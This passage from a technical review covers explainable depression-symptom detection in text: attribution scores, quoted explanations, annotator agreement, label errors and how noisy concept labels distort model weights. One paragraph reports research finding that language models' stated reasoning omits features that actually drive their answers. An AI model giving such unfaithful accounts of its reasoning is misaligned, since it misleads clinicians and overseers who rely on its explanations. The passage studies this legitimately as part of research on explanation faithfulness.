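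The theorem concerns questions such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the prediction. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as ordinary neural networks, these scores cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing. The scores depend partly on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the text in question, and completeness requires them to sum to a total that has little to do with small changes.

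This is a worst-case result, so attributions may be more informative for the models that people actually train, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on tables and images. The theorem requires features that can take more than a few values, so it applies to word embeddings, which integrated gradients uses, but not directly to features that record only whether a word is present. A similar problem arises with those features, as the two classifiers above show.

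*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and suggests scoring groups of features instead of individual features. In the invented note, scoring "denies sad" as one unit would give it +0.10, which would at least avoid presenting "sad" as strong support.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. This is much easier with symptoms than with words. Nine yes-or-no symptoms have 512 combinations, so a program can list the diagnosis for every one of them, even if the diagnosis layer is a neural network. No program could do that for the words of a discharge summary. The list would still not show how the symptom predictor responds to the text.

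None of these experiments tested symptom outputs and word scores on the same clinical notes, so the arguments for either method are based mainly on how it works. Researchers could compare the two directly by editing a set of notes and measuring which explanation better predicts the change in diagnosis.

### Explanations written in words

Other systems generate a written explanation or quote one from the text. In *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024) trained models to decide whether a Reddit post shows any symptom of depression and, if so, to quote the passage that shows it. The one-step version uses a single model to output the label followed by the quotation, while the two-step version uses one model to classify the post and another to select the quotation.

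The comparison uses two collections in which annotators marked passages, BDI-Sen and the depression part of PsySym. The table compares one model of each type. Overlap is an F1 score for how well the quoted words match the marked ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | One step: label F1 | One step: overlap | Two steps: label F1 | Two steps: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
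| BDI-Sen | BDI-Sen | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| PsySym | PsySym | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| PsySym | BDI-Sen | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| BDI-Sen | PsySym | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that one step tends to give slightly better explanations and two steps slightly better labels, but the differences are small and vary between collections. The last row is more revealing because the labels remained fairly accurate while the quotations became nearly useless, so a model can evidently classify a post without being able to point to the reason. This may be because the models had learned from only 285 positive posts, which were much shorter than those in PsySym.

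Two psychologists and a speech therapist also judged whether 209 quotations from the one-step model were relevant. They accepted 73%, 53% and 77%, and 86 were relevant according to all three. One quotation they rejected was about thoughts of another person's death, which is related to a symptom of depression but doesn't show that the writer has that symptom.

These tests also measure plausibility. In the two-step version, the model that selects the quotation has no access to how the classifier reached its decision. In the one-step version, the label comes before the quotation, so the quotation cannot have influenced the label, though the same internal computation may have produced both. A simple test would be to delete the quoted passage and classify the post again. If the label stayed the same, the passage was not necessary for that label, though a long post may contain other evidence for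 the same symptom.

The order of the steps also matters in *MATRIX* (Ramnani, Roy and Sheth, 2026), which converts a person's answers into a yes-or-no PHQ-9 checklist, derives a severity score and a diagnosis, and only then has a language model write the reasons. The reasons can cite the checklist, which the system used to reach the diagnosis. But a five-layer neural network weighs the symptoms, while the written reasons draw on clinical guidelines, so they may describe how a clinician would get from the checklist to the diagnosis rather than how the network did.

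Large language models often write their reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning could affect the answer. But Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* that stated reasoning systematically omits features that drive the answer. They rely on two general studies from 2023, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which are weak evidence of how often current models omit such features when reasoning about clinical notes.

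In their own experiments, they instead looked inside eleven open models and found directions that correspond to 17 broad groups of diagnoses, such as circulatory and respiratory disease. Strengthening these directions changed the models' answers, and in the Qwen models it added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases. This suggests a way to test stated reasons. If a model's stated reason for a diagnosis is heart disease, researchers could weaken the circulatory direction and see whether the answer changes. However, the groups are far too broad to test a reason such as poor sleep.

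To test whether a model's diagnosis depends on its stated reasons, researchers would have to edit the note. Suppose a model gives insomnia and fatigue as its reasons for diagnosing depression, in a note that also lists an antidepressant. If removing both symptoms leaves the diagnosis unchanged and removing the drug reverses it, the diagnosis did not depend on the stated reasons.

### Word scores for each symptom

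Attribution and symptom outputs work well together because attribution can explain how the text leads to each symptom output, which a bottleneck leaves unexplained. A program scores the words for each symptom output instead of for the diagnosis. Suppose that a low-mood predictor outputs 0.9 for the version of the invented note with "sad" alone and 0.1 for each of the other three versions. "Sad" then has a Shapley value of +0.4 and "denies" has one of −0.4. "Sad" is still highlighted, but the reader also sees a low-mood output of 0.1 and an equally strong negative score for "denies", and is therefore much less likely to conclude that the patient is sad.

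If the diagnosis layer is a weighted sum, the two steps combine exactly. With φ₁ to φₖ as a word's Shapley values for the k symptoms and w₁ to wₖ as the weights of those symptoms, the word's Shapley value for the log-odds of the diagnosis is

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Suppose that "tired" adds 0.6 to the fatigue output, which has a weight of 1, and 0.1 to the low-mood output, which has a weight of 1.5. The word then adds 0.75 to the log-odds, of which 0.15 comes through the low-mood output. An attribution for the whole model would give only the total. The breakdown by symptom shows the clinician that "tired" counted partly as evidence of low mood.

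Word scores for symptoms can also help find leakage, such as when the words that raise an insomnia output are about hopelessness rather than sleep. They can sometimes distinguish a denied symptom from one the note never mentions. The output may be near 0 in both cases, but a denial leaves large scores that cancel out, while a note that never mentions the symptom should have few large scores for it.

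The limits of attribution still apply within each symptom predictor. The word scores depend on the method and the baseline, and they don't reliably predict what the output would be if the note were worded differently. They also show where the evidence is, but not why it affected the output. In the earlier constructed case, a note that a patient "sees friends less" led to an output of 0.6 for loss of interest. Attribution would probably highlight those words, but the clinician still wouldn't know whether the predictor had ruled out tiredness as the reason or had only learned that people who write about seeing friends less are often depressed.

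## How reliable symptom labels are

Researchers train and test symptom predictors on text that people have labeled. If the labels are unreliable, a predictor's high score means little, so most studies report how well their annotators agreed.

### Agreement beyond chance

If a symptom is rare, two annotators who answer "no" nearly every time will usually agree, even if they hardly read the text. Kappa corrects for this:

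κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes".

Suppose two annotators check 100 posts for insomnia. Each finds it in 10 posts, but only 5 posts are marked by both. They agree on these 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had instead marked 50 posts, with 45 in common, they would still agree on 90 of the 100, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Fleiss's kappa extends the calculation to three or more annotators.

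### A symptom mentioned and a symptom present

Zhang and colleagues had three volunteers label each sentence for PsySym, after training and a screening test. Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.77 on whether a sentence concerns a given symptom, but only 0.25 on whether the symptom is actually present rather than denied or in doubt, which is what a diagnosis depends on.

The figure is low partly because about 86% of the answers to the second question were "present". The published numbers imply that two annotators agreed about 82% of the time, compared with 76% by chance. But when one annotator considered a symptom denied or doubtful, another agreed only about 35% of the time.

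Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous wording, missing context and different interpretations. They trained their model to predict the share of annotators who would doubt the symptom, and its average error was 0.136, not much worse than a single annotator's (0.117). A "status" output of 0.8 therefore means that about a fifth of annotators would doubt the symptom, not that the patient has an 80% chance of having it.

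Even the 0.77 is probably higher than it would be on ordinary posts. The researchers chose the sentences that most resembled descriptions of symptoms, partly because early tests had shown poor agreement on unusual wording. They also counted a symptom as relevant if just one of the three annotators said so.

### Agreement and accuracy by symptom

Nguyen and colleagues tested their nine symptom classifiers on about 100 hand-labelled posts per symptom, and two people labelled at least 50 of these. The table compares their results with those for the closest PsySym categories. For PsySym, kappa measures agreement only on whether the sentence concerns the symptom.

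| Symptom | Kappa, Nguyen and colleagues | Classifier F1, Nguyen and colleagues | Kappa, PsySym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Low mood | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Appetite or eating | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Sleep | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Agitation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Fatigue | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Low self-esteem or guilt | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Concentration | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
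| Self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The two core symptoms of depression, low mood and loss of interest, are among the harder symptoms for both annotators and classifiers to identify, which is a problem because the DSM-5 rule requires at least one of them. Suicidal thoughts are easier, probably because people express them in more distinctive words. Agreement on sleep and self-esteem differs by almost 0.2 between the two collections, so it evidently depends on the texts and instructions as well as on the symptom.

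Classifier accuracy tends to rise with agreement between annotators, but the correlation is just over 0.5, which could easily be chance with only nine symptoms. Eating is a clear exception. Ambiguous texts probably explain some of the low scores, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but the classifiers also have faults of their own. Of the 100 posts for loss of interest, 75 showed the symptom. If F1 refers to the positive class, as it does in the paper's depression results, labelling every post positive would have scored 0.86, well above the classifier's 0.54.

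### Labels based on the Beck inventory

*DepreSym* (Pérez and Parapar, 2023) collects 21,580 Reddit sentences with labels for the 21 symptoms of the Beck inventory. A sentence counted as relevant if it was about the symptom and gave information about the writer's own state. "Low electrolytes can cause a person to feel low on energy" does not count because it gives no information about the writer.

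A psychologist, a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher labelled the sentences. The median kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.38 on the first three symptoms. After a meeting to resolve ambiguities, they relabelled the same sentences and the median rose to 0.55. The median across all 21 symptoms was 0.58. Good instructions evidently help, but the annotators still disagreed often after discussing the task at length.

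In *Online expressions, offline struggles*, Aragón, López-Monroy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on labels from the same project. The best model had an average F1 of 0.74 across 21 separate classifiers. When limited to one label per sentence, it often confused related symptoms, such as loss of pleasure with loss of interest, and past failure with self-dislike.

Some of these confusions come from the labels. The annotators checked only the highest-ranked sentences for each symptom, so a sentence about two symptoms could easily have a label for just one. A more serious problem for diagnosis is that a sentence can count as relevant to a symptom even when the writer denies having it. Aragón and colleagues give "I never get fatigued" as an example of a sentence relevant to fatigue. This is sensible for a search engine, but a high fatigue output for that sentence would mislead a clinician.

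Interviews may be easier to label, since the interviewer can ask about symptoms directly. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.71 among three trained annotators for symptom summaries of such interviews, and 0.84 after they had worked towards a consensus. The first figure better indicates how reliably one person can do the task.

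### Annotators who agree and are wrong

Kappa measures how much annotators agree, but they can agree on a wrong label. The PRIMATE collection has 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum for help with depression, with a label for each PHQ-9 symptom. Its five crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.67, which rose to 0.85 after mental health professionals became involved.

Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, rechecked the PRIMATE labels for loss of interest in 170 posts. Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, marked whether each post mentioned the symptom and whether it gave clear evidence that the person had lost a former interest. Her agreement with the PRIMATE labels, measured by kappa, was 0.09 on the first question and 0.03 on the second. Of the posts labelled positive in PRIMATE, she judged that 27% mentioned the symptom and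 9% gave clear evidence of it.

The researchers selected the 170 posts from a random sample of 200 because a classifier had made at least one symptom error on each. They make up most of the sample, so this selection cannot have biased the results much towards difficult cases. A bigger limitation is that one person rechecked all the labels for loss of interest, which is hard to define. Still, a classifier that reproduced PRIMATE's labels perfectly would usually be wrong by her standard when it reported this symptom.

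### Language models as annotators

In 2023, Pérez and Parapar gave GPT-4 the same instructions as their three annotators. Its kappa with each annotator was between 0.52 and 0.54, slightly below the annotators' agreement with each other. GPT-4 found 93% of the sentences that all three considered relevant, but its positive labels were far less reliable than its negative ones. Of the sentences it marked as relevant, at least two annotators agreed on 56%, and all three agreed on 33%.

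Current models are much better, and may now be more reliable than the human annotator. In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5's labels with Rizwan's own on 150 tweets and found low agreement (kappa = 0.28). Rizwan then reread the 71 disagreements against the written rules. He chose the model's label for 47, kept his own for 17 and gave the other 7 a new label. Most of the disagreements were over tweets he had first marked as symptomatic because of their emotional tone, a topic word, a reaction to entertainment or a statement about somebody else, all of which the rules excluded.

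Rizwan is a computer scientist, and he was reviewing his own earlier decisions. So the comparison is good evidence that the model followed written rules more consistently than one person did, but it does not show how the model would compare with a psychiatrist.

### Accuracy on text without symptoms

Rizwan and colleagues also trained a smaller classifier on sentences that a psychologist had labelled. It reached an average F1 of 0.90 on held-out sentences from the same collection, but all of those sentences contained a symptom, so the classifier only had to identify which.

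Most tweets contain no symptom. When the researchers ran the classifier on Twitter with a standard relevance filter, only 9% to 13% of the tweets it flagged expressed a symptom. Stricter thresholds and a better filter that included a language model raised this to between 48% and 59%. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a language model that extracts Beck symptoms without task-specific training. The model's precision was much lower on all 2,529 sentences than on the roughly 550 that contained a symptom, while its recall hardly changed. Accuracy measured only on sentences that contain symptoms is therefore little help in predicting false alarms in a long patient record.

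### Where the errors come from

Most false symptom labels come from a few kinds of sentence. The examples are from the studies above, and the researchers paraphrased or invented some of them.

| Kind of error | Example | Label a careless reader might give | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "haven't had a suicidal thought in ages" | Suicidal thoughts | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Past symptom | "I don't have insomnia any more, but I'm still depressed" | Insomnia | Zhang and colleagues |
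| Hypothetical symptom | "If I lost my appetite for days at a time" | Appetite change | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Another person's symptom | "my brother has been so tired since starting his new job" | Fatigue | Rizwan and colleagues |
| Figure of speech | "this meme killed me" | Suicidal thoughts | Rizwan and colleagues |
| Ordinary state | "I can't concentrate on that movie" | Poor concentration | Nguyen and colleagues |
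| Neighbouring symptom | "I have trouble calming down at night and falling asleep" | Agitation or poor sleep, but not both | Aragón and colleagues |

The insomnia example is difficult even for careful annotators because the sentence denies one symptom and affirms another. PsySym's final labels give each sentence a single status, which is negative if any symptom in it is denied or doubtful. Under that rule, the writer's depression would also count as doubtful. Such mixed sentences make up only 2.8% of the collection.

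Descriptions of other people's symptoms are more common. Milintsevich and colleagues found them in 18 of their 170 posts. Ordinary states are probably the hardest category, since a sentence may be true of the writer without indicating a symptom. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one complaint about a film means little, while repeated complaints could matter. An annotator who sees only one sentence cannot tell whether the complaint is repeated.

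### Errors inherited from rules

Labelling by hand is slow, so many researchers use rules. NegEx, a widely used program for clinical notes, searches for phrases such as "denies" or "no evidence of" and treats findings within a few words of them as negated. The keyword rule behind ShifaMind's concept labels is similar. Nguyen and colleagues removed posts in which a word such as "not" or "never" came before a symptom phrase.

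Rules like these fail in predictable ways. "I have never been so tired" contains "never" before "tired", but describes severe fatigue. "Insomnia resolved in March" has no negation before the symptom, so a simple rule would count it as current insomnia. A classifier trained on the resulting labels learns to repeat these mistakes if they are regular enough. If researchers test it on labels from the same rule, the repeated mistakes count as correct answers, and the reported accuracy measures agreement with the rule.

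Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by testing on posts that people had labelled, which also let them measure how much their filters helped. Putting all the rejected posts back into the training data lowered the average symptom F1 by nearly 0.12. Cheerful posts that contained a symptom phrase, such as one about staying up all night gaming with friends, lowered it the most, by about 0.04. Posts about other people lowered it by about 0.03, and posts with negated symptoms and posts with hypothetical ones by about 0.02 each.

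### Symptoms the text never mentions

In PRIMATE, "yes" means the post contains an answer to the PHQ-9 question about a symptom, and "no" means it does not. Milintsevich and colleagues list the two groups as "present" and "absent", which makes poor concentration absent from 1,808 of the 2,003 posts, although the writers were seeking help with depression and many of them surely had trouble concentrating.

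An invented calculation shows how little silence may reveal. Suppose that 40% of patients have poor concentration, that 10% of those mention it, and that nobody else does. Among patients who don't mention it, the share who have it is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6) = 0.375

When a text doesn't mention the symptom, the probability that the patient has it falls only from 40% to 37.5%. But a model trained with every such text labelled "absent" would learn to output a probability near 0. It would be estimating the chance that the text mentions the symptom, and a clinician would probably read the output as the chance that the patient has it.

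The same mistake can occur when annotators never looked for a symptom. PsySym's annotators checked each sentence only for symptoms typical of one disorder. When Zhang and colleagues treated all the unchecked symptoms as absent, the average AUC of their combined model was 91.0 on a scale of 100. Leaving the unchecked symptoms out of training raised it to 92.2. The best version reached 92.9 by adding negative labels only where an earlier model had given the symptom a very low probability. Similarly, text that doesn't mention a symptom needs a third label, "not mentioned".

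### Diagnoses are uncertain too

Clinicians' diagnoses are also an imperfect standard for judging these outputs, because clinicians disagree with each other. In the DSM-5 field trials, which Regier, Narrow and colleagues reported in 2013, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and their agreement on major depressive disorder had a kappa of 0.28. This is not directly comparable with the figures for text, because annotators read identical words, whereas a patient may give different answers in a second interview. Still, a model trained on one clinician's diagnoses learns from labels that another clinician would often have assigned differently.

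In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict totals on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, from transcripts in which people described a happy memory and a painful one. In the test they reviewed, a total of 5 or more counted as depression. The model contradicted the questionnaire with a confidence of at least 0.95 in 16 cases, and two psychiatrists examined all of them.

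In 12 cases, both psychiatrists agreed with the model. In ten of these, they judged the participant at least mildly depressed despite a questionnaire score below 5. They suggested that some participants had little awareness of their mood, or experienced distress mainly as physical complaints. In the other 4 cases, the psychiatrists disagreed with each other. One thought that the model had mistaken a participant's past symptoms for current ones, while the other accepted the model's prediction because the participant often mentioned panic and depression.

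These results do not establish that the model was more accurate than the questionnaire. The psychiatrists were also commenting on the model's explanations, which may have influenced them, and they judged the transcripts without interviewing anyone. In several cases they sided with the model while noting that the transcript contained too little about the person's current mood. Nobody reviewed the cases where the model and the questionnaire agreed, and the psychiatrists might have rejected both in some of them.

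### When a symptom output and a diagnosis conflict

Suppose a classifier predicts depression, but its symptom predictor gives low mood a probability of 0.1. The diagnosis may be wrong, the symptom predictor may have missed an unusual description of sadness, or the patient may be sad but not have written about it. Both predictions may also be right, because a patient can meet the DSM-5 criteria for depression through loss of interest without low mood.

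When a predicted symptom conflicts with the predicted diagnosis, the less reliable of the two is more likely to be wrong, but the conflict alone does not show which one is. Suppose, to simplify, that the symptom and the diagnosis always go together in reality, that the diagnosis is right 85% of the time and the symptom output 75%, and that their errors are independent. They then conflict in 32.5% of cases. Only the symptom output is wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all cases, and only the diagnosis is wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. A clinician who rejected the diagnosis at every conflict would be wrong about two times in three. Rereading the text can reveal a missed or misread symptom, but if the text never mentions the patient's mood, the clinician has to ask about it.

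## What symptom errors do to an explanation

When symptom outputs are wrong, a clinician reading about one patient sees false symptoms. The errors also distort the weights that a diagnosis layer learns from many patients, so the model's general account of depression is wrong too.

### Errors in one patient's list

Suppose 10% of patients have insomnia, and a detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Among 1,000 patients, the detector correctly flags 80 of the 100 who have insomnia and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who don't. Only 80 of its 170 detections (47%) are right, compared with 810 of its 830 negative results (98%).

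At a clinic where 40% of patients have insomnia, 84% of the same detector's detections would be right. A hospital therefore can't take the share of correct detections from a study of different patients. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* likewise requires that the patients used to validate diagnosis codes be interchangeable with the patients under study.

Errors add up over a list of symptoms. If a patient has none of nine symptoms and each detector errs independently with a specificity of 0.9, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Only about 1 such patient in 1,100 would have five or more false detections, so independent errors rarely take a patient from no symptoms to the five-symptom threshold for depression. But if a patient has four symptoms, all correctly detected, there is a 41% chance that at least one false detection brings the count to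 five or more.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a program that checks images of Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are correct, and the program judges each one separately. Blurrier images made each judgement only a few points less accurate, but they raised the share of boards with at least one wrong judgement from a quarter to more than half.

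Correct diagnoses also come with wrong symptoms. Suppose a patient has six of the nine symptoms, and a rule diagnoses depression if the detectors report at least five. With the error rates above, the rule diagnoses this patient correctly 72% of the time. In about three quarters of these correct diagnoses, at least one of the nine outputs is wrong, and in about a third, the detectors report a symptom that the patient doesn't have.

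### Weights that shrink

In a linear model with a single yes-or-no predictor, the fitted slope is the average outcome of patients with a detection minus the average outcome of the rest. Suppose that insomnia adds β points to a severity score and that the detector's errors are random. Let PPV be the share of positive detections that are right and NPV the share of negative ones. Insomnia then adds PPV × β points on average among patients with a detection, and (1 − NPV) × β among the others, so

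slope = PPV × β − (1 − NPV) × β = (PPV + NPV − 1) × β

For the insomnia detector, the multiplier is 0.47 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.45. If insomnia really adds 4 points, the model's estimate will be about 1.8. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) credits Aigner (1973) with working out this bias.

The multiplier depends on how common the symptom is, even if the detector stays the same:

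| Patients with the symptom | Detections that are right | Negative answers that are right | Slope multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 99.5% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 47% | 98% | 0.45 |
| 40% | 84% | 87% | 0.71 |

Two equally important symptoms with equally good detectors can therefore get very different weights because one is rare. A clinician who ranked symptoms by weight might underrate suicidal thoughts just because few patients have them.

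Logistic regression has no exact equivalent of this multiplier. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the usual shrinkage factor for random error is only approximately right for logistic regression, and only if the effect is modest or the error is small.

The smaller weight is right for prediction and misleads only a reader who takes it as a measure of how much insomnia matters. An independently trained diagnosis layer instead keeps the full 4 points, which makes prediction worse because every false detection adds 4 points to the score of a patient who sleeps well.

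### An irrelevant symptom that looks important

With several correlated symptoms, random errors can also give weight to a symptom that doesn't matter. Let T₁ and T₂ be the true severities of two symptoms, say low mood and fatigue, each standardised to a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6. Only low mood affects the outcome y:

y = βT₁ + influences unrelated to either symptom

The model's input for fatigue is exact, but its input for low mood is X₁ = T₁ + error, where the true symptom T₁ and the random error each have a variance of 1. Half of the variance of X₁ therefore comes from T₁, which is what a reliability of 0.5 means.

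Least squares chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ so that the weighted sum has the same covariance with each predictor as y has. This gives one equation for each predictor:

2w₁ + 0.6w₂ = β

0.6w₁ + w₂ = 0.6β

The solution is w₁ = 0.64β/1.64 = 0.39β and w₂ = 0.6β/1.64 = 0.37β. Low mood loses more than half of its weight, and fatigue, which has no effect, looks almost as important.

Fatigue gets this weight because it is a second clue to low mood. When the prediction of low mood is poor, knowing that the patient is tired helps the model estimate how low their mood is. This improves the model's predictions, but a clinician who reads the weights will conclude that fatigue contributes to the outcome in its own right. A similar effect may explain the implausible weight on coronary atherosclerosis in CHiLL, whose developers suspected poor answers from the language model.

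The near tie depends partly on the scale. Rescaling the noisy reading to a variance of 1 would raise its weight to 0.55β and leave fatigue at 0.37β. Yes-or-no symptoms also need their own calculation, because errors can only lower the reading of a present symptom and raise that of an absent one. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns for this reason that the classical formulas may not apply to categories. If each symptom is present in half of the patients, their correlation is 0.6, and the detector for low mood has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, the weights are 0.54β for low mood and 0.37β for fatigue, so the irrelevant symptom again gets more than a third of the true effect.

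More data does not remove the false weights that symptom errors can create. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. When they controlled for recorded temperature, the link between ice cream and deaths disappeared. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of the heat, with a reliability of 0.4, they found a false link in 92% of 10,000 simulations. In other calculations with the same reliability, the rate of false findings was 20% with 120 cases and moderately strong correlations, and 76% with 30,000 cases and much weaker correlations. The intended rate was 5%. A larger sample makes the estimate of a false weight more precise, so the weight looks more convincing.

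A better test would check whether the weight on fatigue exceeds what measurement error alone would produce. *The new accounting for expected adjusted effect test (AEAE test)* describes such a test, and its formula gives the same 0.37β here. But the researcher has to know the reliability of the low-mood output, and few studies in this field report the information needed to estimate it.

### Errors that depend on the diagnosis

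When a model uses only one symptom, errors that depend on the diagnosis can give weight to a symptom unrelated to it, while random errors can only weaken the weight of a related one. For example, suppose 40% of patients have insomnia whether or not they are depressed, and a detector finds every case. Among patients without insomnia, it wrongly reports insomnia in 60% of those with depression and 10% of those without. It then reports insomnia in 76% of depressed patients and 46% of the others, so a diagnosis layer will give insomnia a positive weight for depression even though the two are unrelated in this population.

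*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) studies this problem in labels assigned by a language model. In its LinkedIn data, the cases the model missed were better paid than the ones it found, and these misses accounted for all the bias in the estimated effect. The paper argues that precision, the usual check, is the wrong one, because the bias depends on how many cases the model misses in each group and which ones. Here too, the bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

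*Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* notes that random misclassification in epidemiology usually pulls estimates towards zero, but lists as an exception studies where people report both their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire. The equivalent in clinical text is one annotator or language model labelling both the symptoms and the diagnosis from the same note.

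These errors are also much worse for the individual patient. A note might describe a tired, quiet man who takes an antidepressant for nerve pain. If the symptom predictor responds to a general impression of "depressed patient", it may raise its outputs for low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, fatigue and guilt all at once. Independent errors would give all five false symptoms to 1 in 1,100 patients who have none of them. But if the general impression is wrong for 1 in 50 such patients, each of those patients gets all five.

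The list of predicted symptoms will look excellent because it meets the five-symptom rule, includes both core symptoms and agrees with the diagnosis. Clinicians reasonably treat agreement among symptoms as evidence, because independent mistakes seldom agree, but here all five outputs repeat the same mistake. Leakage can produce the same pattern. The most direct check is to measure false detections separately in patients with and without the diagnosis.

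### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers can measure the effect of bad labels by corrupting a known share of labels they mostly trust. The two fullest studies, both from 2025, used photographs. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, expect their main findings to carry over to models that work with language, but say that suitable annotated datasets for testing this are not yet systematically available.

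They used a bird dataset with 200 species and 112 concepts, such as back colour, and an animal dataset with 50 species and 85 concepts. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, then trained the concept predictor and the final layer independently.

| Labels flipped | Birds: concepts right | Birds: species right | Animals: concepts right | Animals: species right |
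|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

Corrupting the species labels instead did little harm. Concept errors are more damaging partly because there are so many concepts. A concept accuracy of 96.5% means about 4 wrong concepts per bird, and 85.4% means about 16.

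The errors were also concentrated in a minority of concepts. About 23% of the bird concepts lost more accuracy than the average. With 40% of labels flipped, the model was right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all among the less accurate ones, so the noise did the most damage to the most important reasons in the explanation.

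Park and colleagues suspect that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise makes rare but informative concepts especially hard to learn. Arithmetic supports the second suggestion. If 10% of texts show a symptom and annotators flip 10% of labels at random, half of the positive labels are false. If they flip 40%, 86% of the positive labels are false. For a common symptom, the same error rates make a much smaller share of the positive labels false.

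Flipping labels also changed the weights. With 20% of labels flipped, the most important concepts for Le Conte's sparrow stayed in roughly the same order, but at 40% they lost most of their influence and irrelevant concepts gained large weights, much as in the calculation with low mood and fatigue.

This explains why corrections did not fully restore the models' accuracy. When the researchers replaced every concept output with its true value, the model trained on clean data identified 99.8% of the birds. The model trained with 20% of labels flipped identified 95.7%, and the one with 40% flipped identified 53.1%, which is less than the clean model achieved without any corrections. A final layer that has learned the wrong weights can make only limited use of true symptoms. Models trained on noisy labels were also less robust to a few mistakes in the corrections.

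Joint training gave the most worrying result. With 40% of the animal labels flipped, the jointly trained model still identified 81.7% of the animals, although only 57.4% of its concept outputs were right, compared with 50% by chance. The independently trained model got 75.3% of its concepts right but identified only 41.9% of the animals. Choosing between the two by final accuracy would therefore mean picking the model whose explanations were close to worthless.

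A smaller experiment supports this. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe each bird species with the same list of concepts. Its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time, but a model trained on them identified 68.5% of the birds. Flipping 10% of the labels at random had reduced accuracy more. This is probably because ChatGPT described species instead of individual photographs, so all birds of one species got the same description. A wrong description can still identify a species if it is consistent. Current models would surely describe birds better, but the result shows that errors reduce accuracy very little when they depend on the correct answer.

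### Training that tolerates wrong labels

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective instead. It adapts a method for training language models on people's preferences between answers. Ordinary training moves a concept output towards its label every time. The new method draws a yes or no at random, using the output's current probability, and moves the output towards the label only if the draw differs from the label. If the model gives the label a probability of p, the ordinary step is proportional to 1 − p and the average new step to (1 − p)².

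A theorem shows that wrong labels distort the new updates less than the ordinary ones. This result is weaker than it seems, because the updates from correct labels are smaller too, and halving the ordinary updates would also satisfy the theorem. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments, which used the same two collections and a set of celebrity faces with only six concepts.

When the researchers randomly flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, models trained with ordinary joint training lost a good deal of accuracy on concepts and final answers, except on the animals. Models trained with the new objective mostly stayed accurate, and corrections still worked except at the highest noise levels. In a more realistic test, the researchers flipped labels more often when the original annotator was unsure, from 10% of the most confident labels to 40% of the least confident. Models trained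 with the new objective correctly identified 79.3% of the birds, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training.

They also confused labels within groups of related concepts, as when an annotator records brown wings instead of red ones. The table shows the results for birds.

| Groups altered | Ordinary: concept AUC | Ordinary: species right | New objective: concept AUC | New objective: species right |
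|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 75.3% | 0.95 | 80.0% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 74.1% | 0.94 | 79.6% |
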